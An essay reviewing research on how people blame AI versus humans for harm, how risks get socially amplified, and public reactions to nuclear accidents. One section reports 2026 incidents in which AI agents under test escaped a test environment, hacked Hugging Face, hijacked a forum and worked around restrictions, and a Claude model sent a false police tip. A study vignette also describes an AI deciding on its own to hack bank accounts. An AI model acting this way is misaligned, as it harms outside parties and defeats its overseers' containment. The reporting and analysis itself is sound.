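In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50 percent chance of success. When the gamble failed and many people died, participants judged the algorithm's decision more harmful and less moral than the same decision by the politician. When the politician or algorithm took the safe option, participants judged the two about equally. In another story, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and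 injures a pedestrian. Participants judged this more harshly when the car had no driver, and they tended to see the driverless car's action as slightly more intentional than the human driver's.

In discrimination cases, by contrast, participants judged a human more harshly than an algorithm for a biased decision about hiring, promotion or college admission. They also gave a human more credit for correcting a bias.

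Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They base this partly on participants' ratings of each action's harm, intention and wrongness, which they put on scales from 0 to 1. Leaving out a constant, their estimates were:

human wrongness = 0.182 × harm − 0.163 × intention + 0.513 × harm × intention

machine wrongness = 0.345 × harm − 0.168 × intention + 0.303 × harm × intention

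When an action goes from harmless (0) to extremely harmful (1) but seems completely unintentional, its perceived wrongness rises by 0.18 if a human did it and 0.35 if a machine did, so people are less forgiving of a machine's accident. If the action seems fully intentional, the rise is about 0.70 for a human (0.182 + 0.513) and 0.65 for a machine (0.345 + 0.303). Intention therefore nearly quadruples the effect of harm on perceived wrongness for a human and nearly doubles it for a machine.

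The claim that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes is too simple. Harm alone accounted for more than 40 percent of the variance in ratings of wrongness for both humans and machines, while intention alone accounted for 2 percent at most. The figure for intention is low partly because some of the stories described good deeds, which people can also intend. Ratings of harm and intention also depend on whether a human or a machine acted, but the equations treat them as if they didn't, which Hidalgo and colleagues themselves call a "heroic assumption".

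### Less outrage at algorithms

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, with participants including Americans, Britons and employees of Norwegian technology firms. Their material drew on an Amazon program that marked down CVs mentioning women's colleges. Amazon says it never used the program to choose staff. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible, because they saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decisions. Companies also got less praise when an algorithm, rather than an employee, reduced gender inequality.

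This is compatible with the harsher judgments of machines in accidents. People partly excuse a human driver who crashes, because the driver plainly didn't mean to hit anyone. When a person makes a biased hiring decision, people suspect a bad intention and judge the act more harshly for it. They excuse a machine less for lacking bad intentions, but also suspect it less of having them, so they judge it more harshly than a human for a crash and less harshly for biased hiring. Hidalgo and colleagues found both patterns using the same method, so the contrast probably comes from the kind of harm and not from differences between research teams.

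Another driving experiment fits this account. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 325 Chinese participants who had read about a fatal crash in a semi-automated car. On average, participants rated the human driver's blame at 7.42 out of 10 when the driver caused the crash, and the blame of the automated system and its manufacturer at 7.92 when the system caused it. The difference is small, at 0.27 of a standard deviation. Because the question named the system and the manufacturer together, the result doesn't show which of them people blamed. Chu and colleagues add that judging a machine more harshly may be reasonable, since people have grounds to be sceptical of a new technology or to hold it to a higher standard.

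Outside accidents, people often judge humans more harshly than AI. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, took moral wrongs that people had encountered from AI and wrote matching versions with human culprits. Participants judged the humans' behaviour more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. In their own words, they often described the AI as merely programmed.

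The evidence on discrimination is less settled than the eight studies suggest. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found the reverse in four studies with 1,252 people, although Bigman had also worked on the eight studies. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a survey experiment in which 2,483 people in the Netherlands did not hold public organisations less responsible when an algorithm discriminated.

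*Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. People in groups legally protected from discrimination reacted more negatively when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. If an algorithm appears to use stereotypes, people may stop giving it the benefit of the doubt they give to a calculation.

### User, developer and AI

Most of these stories have a single actor, but real incidents often involve a user, a company and an AI system. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

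In the misuse version, Brown told the AI to break into the accounts. Participants gave him 87 for blame and the AI 47. In another version, he asked only for quick money, and the AI decided on its own to hack. This is misalignment, in which an AI system does something its user never wanted. Brown's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. In the most autonomous version, Brown only mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI set out on its own to gain money and influence. The ratings were almost the same, at 49 for Brown and 73 for the AI.

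Blame therefore didn't rise steadily with the AI's autonomy. Participants seem to have cared whether the AI chose the crime, but not whether it also chose the goal. However, each version had just over 50 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Brown's blame rating of 49 is strange because he had only talked about his plans. Participants may have felt that some human must share the blame, or they may have marked the middle of the scale when they were unsure.

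Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Each row of the table compares a human and an AI in the same role.

| Part in the hacking | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack, and did it | 94 | 74 |

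The human got at least 20 points more than the AI in every row. So people appear to treat an AI that chooses a crime as a culprit, though a lesser one than a human who does the same, and not as a natural event like a storm. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré observed that when a human act and a natural event combine to cause harm, people tend to pick out the human act as the cause. In the misalignment story, people picked out the AI rather than Brown, though his innocent request gave them little reason to choose him.

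Participants had no company to blame in these stories, so they might have blamed the AI in place of its developer. Another experiment tested this by adding the developer to the stories. In the misuse story, the developer released the system to beat its competitors even though its own security tests had shown that the system could attack banks. In the misalignment story, it had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer's causal role about as high as Brown's in the misuse story and about as high as the AI's in the misalignment story. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of Brown, especially in the misalignment story, but left their ratings of the AI almost unchanged. People who blame an AI are therefore not just using it as a substitute for the developer.

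Some legal scholars worry about a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous system does. These participants left no such gap, since they blamed the AI and still saw the developer as a major cause. But the developer was careless in both stories, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a company that had tested its system properly.

How an incident report describes the technology may also affect who is blamed. In a final experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. In the misalignment story, the tool's blame rating was 79, slightly above the undivided AI's 74, while Brown's fell from 50 to 28. Describing a system as a chain of technical parts could draw attention away from the people involved, although the only person in this version was the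 user.

### When the programmers come into view

The presence of programmers can change people's judgments even when nobody has been careless. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults a version of the trolley problem. A runaway mine train will kill the four miners on board unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant judged one of four decision-makers.

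| Whose decision people judged | Said diverting was permissible | Said they should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot, with a mention that company engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, who programmed the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly. Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to accept the same act by the same robot. Acceptance was 9.2 percentage points lower when they were asked whether the act was permissible (p = 0.029) and 10.4 points lower when they were asked what the robot should do (p = 0.008). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if mentioning the engineers had no effect.

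Permissibility was 8.1 points lower for the engineers than for the plain robot, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither the programmed robot nor the engineers differed significantly from the repairman on what the decision-maker should do.

Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Programming a robot to sacrifice one person turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, and people may dislike the rule more than the single act. Or people may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. When participants explained their answers, 12.4 percent of those who judged the programmed robot raised the second objection, compared with 7.6 percent of those who judged the plain robot. But only 5.6 percent raised it about the engineers, so it can't be the full explanation.

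The participants judged what someone ought to do, not whom to blame afterwards. The result still suggests a problem for companies that disclose how their systems make trade-offs, because people may stop accepting what a system does once they learn that someone planned it.

### Autonomy, sentience and human-likeness

Autonomy strongly affected whom people blamed for the bank hacking, but it seems to have much less effect on how dangerous people think AI is in general. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the first, some participants read that Corion could switch itself on and change its own goals, while others read that it couldn't. On average, the first group rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100, and the second group rated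 it at 12.

In the first experiment, the autonomous version made people see AI as only 0.28 of a standard deviation more harmful. In two later experiments, autonomy accounted for about 1 percent and 0.3 percent of the variance in perceived harm. Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments.

Describing Corion as sentient, or able to feel, had less consistent effects. In one experiment, it raised perceived harm by 0.32 of a standard deviation and support for bans by 0.30. In the next experiment, it had no effect on perceived harm and slightly lowered support for bans. In the largest experiment, it affected neither.

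Pauketat and colleagues also report much larger average effects, of 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience. These averages cover seven outcomes, including how autonomous and sentient Corion seemed, so they are poor measures of fear. The story may also have softened reactions, because Corion did nothing dangerous in it and its boss made it work overtime after it was blamed for a mistake.

Making an AI seem human can increase the blame it receives. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) describes experiments by Minjoo Joo of Sookmyung Women's University, who used real cases such as software that put racist labels on photos. Some participants also read the AI's name, age, height and hobby. People who thought an AI had a more human-like mind blamed it considerably more. They gave the company a smaller share when Joo asked them to divide the blame, but did not blame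 it less when they rated each party separately.

Human-likeness may also affect how risky a system seems before anything goes wrong. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot's picture, name and writing style were each either human-like or machine-like, which made eight designs. For each additional point of human-likeness people perceived on a seven-point scale, they rated the risk of following the advice 0.084 points higher on average.

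That small overall figure combines two opposing links. People who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted its competence more, and this trust went with lower perceived risk. After accounting for this trust, finding the chatbot more human-like went with higher perceived risk.

| Change in perceived risk per point of human-likeness | Little financial knowledge | Much financial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
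| Through trust in competence | −0.093 | −0.060 |
| Direct link | +0.042 (could be zero) | +0.161 |
| Sum of the two | −0.051 | +0.101 |

The sums leave out a weaker link through emotional trust. They suggest that a human-like adviser could make novices slightly less wary and knowledgeable people slightly more so, but a change of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale is tiny. The chatbot's design may not even be the cause, because the eight designs, which Reani and colleagues assigned at random, made no significant difference to trust. Trust was linked only to how human people found the chatbot, and people who readily see a chatbot as human may differ in other ways too.

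### From blame to liability

When people blame an AI system for harm, they might demand less from the company behind it. Blaming the developers might instead strengthen calls for *liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm. Researchers have tested only part of this.

In the most direct test, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to consider a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated than when a human did. Participants saw less prejudice in the algorithm's decision, and therefore less wrongdoing to blame anyone for, so even this test doesn't show that blame moved from the company to the algorithm.

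Joo's experiments come closer to testing a shift in blame, and the shift appeared only when the shares of blame had to add up to a fixed total. A jury faces a similar task when it divides fault between several parties, but voters don't have to divide blame this way, so they can want strict rules for the company while also being angry at its software.

In some cases, using AI may leave a company more exposed to blame. Hidalgo and colleagues told people about offensive advertisements created by either a human marketer or an AI system, then asked whether the creator or the company was more responsible. People assigned more of the responsibility to the company when the creator was an AI. They seem less willing to let a manager pass blame to a program than to an employee. This is compatible with weaker outrage at algorithms, because the company can receive a larger share of a smaller total amount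 of blame.

These experiments did not test whether blaming developers leads people to support stricter liability. Carro and Lagnado measured cause and blame, and Chen and Xie measured moral approval, but neither asked participants about laws. It would be risky to assume that blame leads to such support. In Pauketat and colleagues' data, people who saw AI as more harmful were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Yet describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived harm without raising support for bans.

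How much this matters in court also depends on the liability rule. Under *vicarious liability*, one party pays for harm that another does, as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. If lawmakers applied that principle to AI, the company would have to pay even if a jury put all the blame on the system.

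## Why some accidents change public opinion and others do not

Some accidents alarm people more because they seem to warn of worse ones to come than because of the damage they do. The extent to which people take an accident as such a warning is its *signal potential*. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) notes that a train wreck may kill many people yet disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar. It contrasts this with a mishap at a reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory, which may hurt nobody and still cause great concern if people conclude that the managers do not understand or control the technology.

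Reacting this way can be reasonable. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a new kind of plant is sound, which would mean a 1 percent chance of an accident each year. They think there is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would raise the yearly chance to 50 percent. If the plant has a small accident in its first year, the probability of a flaw becomes:

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

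The chance of another accident the next year rises from about 6 percent to about 43 percent, unless someone finds and repairs the flaw. When a railway already has 1,000 accidents on record, people learn almost nothing about its risk from the next one, however many people it kills. How much a small accident should worry people therefore depends on how little they knew before it and whether it is relevant to what they were unsure about.

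### From the event to the ripples

Kasperson and colleagues included signal potential in a larger model of *social amplification*, the process by which media, groups and institutions enlarge or shrink the effects of a risk event. They borrowed the idea from communications theory, in which everyone who passes on a message strengthens some parts of it and weakens others.

The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a discovery or a report. An agency can choose which parts of a risk to emphasise before the public hears about it. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide when worry about chemicals in food and groundwater was intense. It concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. As a result, journalists and politicians heard from the start about contaminated food and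 water, but not about exposure through the air.

Scientists, agencies, news media, campaigners and friends then pass the information on. Kasperson and colleagues list four features that can increase its effect: the amount of coverage, disputes among experts over the facts, dramatic storytelling, and the associations of words such as "dump". They doubt that balanced coverage helps much, because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones.

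People respond to an accident based on mental shortcuts, their own values, and what they think it signals. If political groups take up the issue, their members' views tend to harden. A place or product can also acquire a *stigma*, a bad image that makes people avoid it.

These responses have secondary effects on sales, house prices, insurance, regulation and trust, and the effects can spread to firms that had nothing to do with the event. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers, including French rivals, fell by more than 25 percent. A response can also add to the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, and shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

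The same process can also reduce public concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues name indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that drew little public interest.

### Explaining afterwards, predicting beforehand

A model with this many factors can explain almost any outcome. Its users can attribute an outcry after an accident to dramatic coverage or a dispute between experts, and the lack of an outcry to something that dampened the response. Kasperson and colleagues say that personal experience of a hazard can either amplify or dampen the response, but they give no rule for predicting which. They called their model a "fledgling conceptual framework" and wrote that its power to predict public responses "must await the test of time".

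The word "amplification" is also problematic because it implies that a risk has a true size, which the public reaction exceeds. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk apart from the socially determined one, but their examples rely on experts' estimates of which risks are minor. In practice, an analyst has to compare the reaction with an estimate of expected harm and accept that the estimate may be wrong.

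The model is still useful as a list of things to investigate. To get a prediction from it, a researcher has to pick one link in the chain and test it.

### The agency and the spill

Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) tested the link between an organisation's behaviour and perceived risk in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*. In three experiments, they gave New Jersey residents invented news stories about chemical hazards. The state environment agency was open and respectful in one version and secretive or dismissive in the other.

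| Story | Readers | Rating with a responsive agency | Rating with an unresponsive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking barrels (1 to 6) | 86 | 4.18 | 4.59 |
| Planned waste incinerator (1 to 6) | 86 | 3.19 | 3.44 |
| Leaking barrels, starker contrast (1 to 6) | 156 | 2.65 | 4.96 |
| Chemical spill (3 to 18) | 499 | 13.42 | 14.18 |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. In the third, perceived seriousness nearly doubled, but the researchers had exaggerated the contrast almost to caricature. The official in the story refused to name the chemicals "because you probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and the residents were furious. Readers also could not look back at the story while answering.

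The spill experiment was more realistic and produced a much smaller effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Another group read about a responsive agency and a spill roughly 100,000 times worse, counting toxicity, exposure and the number of people exposed. These readers rated the situation slightly more serious, but their combined score for seriousness, worry and importance was not significantly higher. Neither the agency's behaviour nor the severity of the spill affected whether people would pay $500 to test their water.

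The agency's behaviour had a detectable effect on the index, but a vast difference in danger did not. This doesn't quite show that behaviour matters more, because only about 96 people read about the worse spill, which could have been too few to detect an effect as small as that of behaviour. Each reader also saw just one spill, and a toxicity figure means little without another to compare it with.

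The unresponsive agency was rude, but it also had no plans to test nearby wells or reconsider its rules. People who live beside a spill have reason to feel less safe when nobody is checking the water. The stories also changed the residents' anger along with the agency's conduct, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Sandman and colleagues describe the overall effect as "significant but not overwhelming".

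### AI agents outside their tests

In 2026, several AI agents affected systems that their developers had not meant them to touch. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced the attack a week earlier without knowing whose agent was responsible (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026). In September, Collins's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (2026) reported a second case, which OpenAI had been slower to disclose.

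Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

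The harm was small compared with a train wreck: a security breach at one company, a hijacked forum, some unwanted activity on websites and a tip that ended up marked as spam. But people were unsure whether developers can contain their systems, and each case bore on that question. The classic psychometric scales never measured "control" in this sense.

The coverage had the features that Kasperson and colleagues describe. In Scientific American, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) said that the agent "ran amok", and a Fortune reporter (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account to a "sci-fi novel". Experts also disagreed in public. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, called the hack a "warning shot" against building smarter models. Others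 pointed out that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, which made the result less surprising. The computer scientist John Thickstun noted that stories about dangerous models also help the company raise money, because investors take them as a sign that the models are powerful.

Because safeguards were missing, the escape is weaker evidence about a chatbot with its safeguards on than an escape from a fully protected system would be. But OpenAI had described the environment as "highly isolated", so the escape is good evidence about how well the company could contain a model during a test.

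Several events of 2026 resemble entries in a table of high-signal events that Kasperson and colleagues drew up in 1988.

| Event in the 1988 table | What people may conclude | A parallel from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waste spreads beyond a disposal site | The managers are not in control | Agents leave their test environments |
| Officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks | An Anthropic researcher quits in September, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives" |
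| Scientists dispute a study | The experts don't understand the hazard | Experts disagree about what the July hack means |
| Regulators call a contaminant's risk very low | The managers don't care who gets hurt | Anthropic calls the impact of Claude's actions minimal |

The parallels are easy to find, which is part of the problem with the model. Someone writing in 1988 could not have predicted which of these events would matter most. Nobody has measured whether people drew these conclusions in 2026.

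The false tip that Anthropic's Claude sent to the Philadelphia police is a real-life parallel to the Sandman experiments. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and other coverage reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip itself did little damage, so they were objecting to the company's conduct. By contrast, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for helping to investigate a breach that OpenAI attributed to one of its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The reactions of one police force and one chief executive do not show what the public thinks, however.

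### The polls before and after

The best available comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025; Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026; Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
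| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |

All of the rise came before the July disclosure. The figure then fell by two points, which is small enough to be chance, so it provides no evidence that the incidents changed opinion. The question may be a poor measure of such a change, because someone can decide that AI companies have lost control of their systems without expecting more trouble in daily life.

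Polls from the same autumn found widespread alarm, but there is no comparable earlier figure to show whether the summer's news increased it. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. YouGov had found 75 percent of Britons concerned about a threat to humanity the previous December, seven months before OpenAI's disclosure. The British figure isn't a baseline for the American poll because the two countries differ, but it shows that worry can reach that level without an escaped agent.

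An AP-NORC poll also can't show whether Anthropic's disclosure changed public opinion, because the results came out the day before it. In the poll, 64 percent of respondents said AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026*, published by Pew Research Center in June, had already found negative views of AI's pace.

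A rise in concern after an incident is hard to interpret when concern was already rising. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report Pew's yearly figures for people who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Among all adults, the share rose from 38 to 52 percent between 2022 and 2023 and was still 52 percent in late June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. A figure of 63 percent for young adults in 2027 would only continue this rise of eight points a year, even if it looked like a reaction to the incidents. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 64 to 71 percent in two years.

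Opinion can also change without such an event. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

Events other than a security breach may also have contributed to public concern about AI in September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and 48 percent wanted a pause. Politico ran the poll in the same month that an Anthropic researcher resigned and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. News of both events probably reached more people than the details of the breach did. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*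 also followed a week of warnings about AI.

Even after the summer's incidents made headlines, Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents. The incidents do not seem to have convinced most people that escaping agents were the main danger.

Two surveys could provide a cleaner test. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so repeating it would allow a before-and-after comparison. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August. Comparing people who answered before 21 July with similar people who answered afterwards would leave little time for slower trends to interfere. It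 would show any initial shift in opinion, but not whether the shift lasted.

### Regulators react

The incidents had a clearer effect on governments than on the polls. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. These are the kind of secondary effects that Kasperson and colleagues had in mind.

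By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside European law.

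The sequence fits the model, but the incidents were not the only possible cause. The FTC began its investigation during the summer and was also looking into privacy. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only on 2 August, so it might have become more active that autumn anyway. The Commission's interest in containment is harder to explain without the incidents.

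The order of events fits the model less well. In the model, public response comes before secondary effects, but regulators acted while answers to the only repeated poll question held steady. They may have been responding directly to the disclosures, or they may have felt free to act because the public was already worried. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if that meant slower development.

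### Large harms with little signal

Some AI harms have affected far more people but drawn less public reaction. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Programs of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year. This one used the predicted cost of a patient's care to estimate need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Correcting the bias would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

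The study is famous among specialists and drew regulators' attention in New York, but it did not lead to anything like the response of 2026. The harm did not happen on a single day or in a single place, and patients who missed out on extra care had no way of knowing that a program was the reason. The explanation was also reassuring, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict and could choose a better one. An agent that leaves its test environment, by contrast, suggests that its designers don't know what it will do next.

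Timing may explain some of the difference. Few people knowingly used AI in 2019, and a similar finding today would reach a more worried public. Still, the comparison shows that a harm to many people can get little notice when it is reported as a statistic. People may have been right to care as much as they did about the escaped agents, because a small breach can warn of a larger one.

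## Nuclear power and chemicals: public dread and strict rules

Reactors and pesticides have been in use for more than half a century, long enough to check whether public alarm led to strict rules and what those rules cost. The psychometric findings clearly predict public demand for strict rules on nuclear power. People dreaded it in 1978 and still did in 2013, and they tend to want stricter rules for hazards they dread. The prediction for chemicals is weaker because they stand out mostly for delayed harm and invisible exposure. These traits belong to the unknown factor, which predicts public reactions poorly.

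### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut the flow of cooling water. Nobody died immediately, and Slovic, in *Perception of risk*, expected few if any later cancer deaths. Cleaning up the reactor still cost about $1 billion. Slovic also listed effects far beyond the plant: stricter rules made reactors more expensive to build and run, reactors around the world ran less, and utilities turned to more expensive energy sources.

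Dread doesn't explain all of that. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. The accident therefore exposed a weakness in how the industry trained its staff and shared what it knew, and even a regulator who felt no dread would have had reason to tighten the rules. Slovic's list doesn't separate changes that addressed this weakness from changes that only responded to public alarm.

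The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. A group led by UN agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, and other estimates are much higher. The reactor was a Soviet design that lacked the containment building most Western plants have, so the accident was fairly weak evidence about reactors in Italy or West Germany. It still changed politics in both countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country then closed its reactors. In Germany, where fallout reached much of the country, the accident became a focal point for a movement that had been protesting at reactor sites since the 1970s, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020).

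### Germany after Fukushima

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power about a decade before the Fukushima accident. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's centre-right government then extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, and over the following weeks an estimated 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power. The government suspended the extensions almost immediately and took eight older reactors offline. By May it had returned to a version of the earlier plan. The eight reactors never restarted, and the last three of the country's 17 closed in April 2023.

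Germany's reactor closures are probably the best evidence that public fear can cause strict policy. As Jarvis and colleagues point out, the economics of German reactors hadn't changed, and Germans learned little from the tsunami about the physical dangers to their own plants. They could still have learned something about how reliable experts are, since Japan was a rich country with a strong engineering tradition. The accident also brought forward closures that an elected government had already planned once, rather than creating the policy from nothing.

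Jarvis and colleagues' published 2022 estimate of the social cost of the closures was €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and most of the cost comes from deaths linked to the extra air pollution. Their 2020 working paper had estimated $12 billion a year, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

A rough calculation shows what a supporter of the closures would have to believe. Suppose a severe accident costs €500 billion. To be worth their cost, the closures would have to prevent:

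€500 billion ÷ €3 billion a year ≈ one accident every 167 years

€500 billion ÷ €8 billion a year ≈ one accident every 63 years

Over the past 40 years, the world has run about 400 reactors and had two accidents on that scale, or one for every 8,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the ten or so German reactors that closed in the period studied would have had one every 800 years. For the benefits of closing them to match the costs, these reactors would have had to be roughly 5 to 13 times as dangerous as the world average, or an accident would have to cost several trillion euros. This calculation leaves out savings on nuclear waste. It also treats one disaster that empties a region as no worse than the same losses spread thinly, which many people would reject. But their preference for spreading losses would have to be very strong to make the benefits match the costs.

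The policy stayed popular, with 81 percent of Germans in favour in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that people may not have known the costs and benefits. A reactor accident is visible, and many Germans remembered the fear after Chernobyl, but nobody can say which coal plant caused a particular death. The effects of dread and of ignorance about coal are hard to separate here, because nearly everyone who dreaded reactors had also never seen a figure for deaths from coal.

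### Nuclear power without its name

An experiment can separate the two by giving everyone the figures. In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) asked 1,226 Americans to design the country's electricity supply for 2050. Participants could combine wind, solar, nuclear, ordinary coal, coal with carbon capture, and natural gas, according to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*. The mix had to meet all demand and halve the power sector's emissions. Half the participants saw the technologies' names and figures for their risks, while the other half saw only the figures. According to Dove and Clark's *Public’s Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, both groups learned how many people had died in each technology's worst accident, so even participants who didn't see the names knew a disaster was possible.

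People who saw the names gave nuclear power a share of the electricity supply 6.6 percentage points smaller than people who didn't. Abdulla and colleagues express this as 40 percent less nuclear generation than people would have chosen without dread. The 6.6-point difference is safer to quote, because the 40 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the press account. A drop of 6.6 points is 40 percent only if people who didn't see the names gave nuclear power 16.5 percent of the supply, but Pacific Standard reports that they wanted it to supply more than a quarter of the country's electricity. In that case, the reduction would be about a quarter.

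Dread is also a less certain explanation. The word "nuclear" brings to mind radioactive waste, weapons and bills as well as accidents, and a death rate does not address those other worries. Hiding the names also hid "solar" and "wind", which many people like. Some participants may have chosen more solar when they could see its name, leaving less room for nuclear power, without dreading reactors. The experiment does show that accurate risk figures alone do not make people treat nuclear power like any other source with the same figures, although participants who saw its name still chose some.

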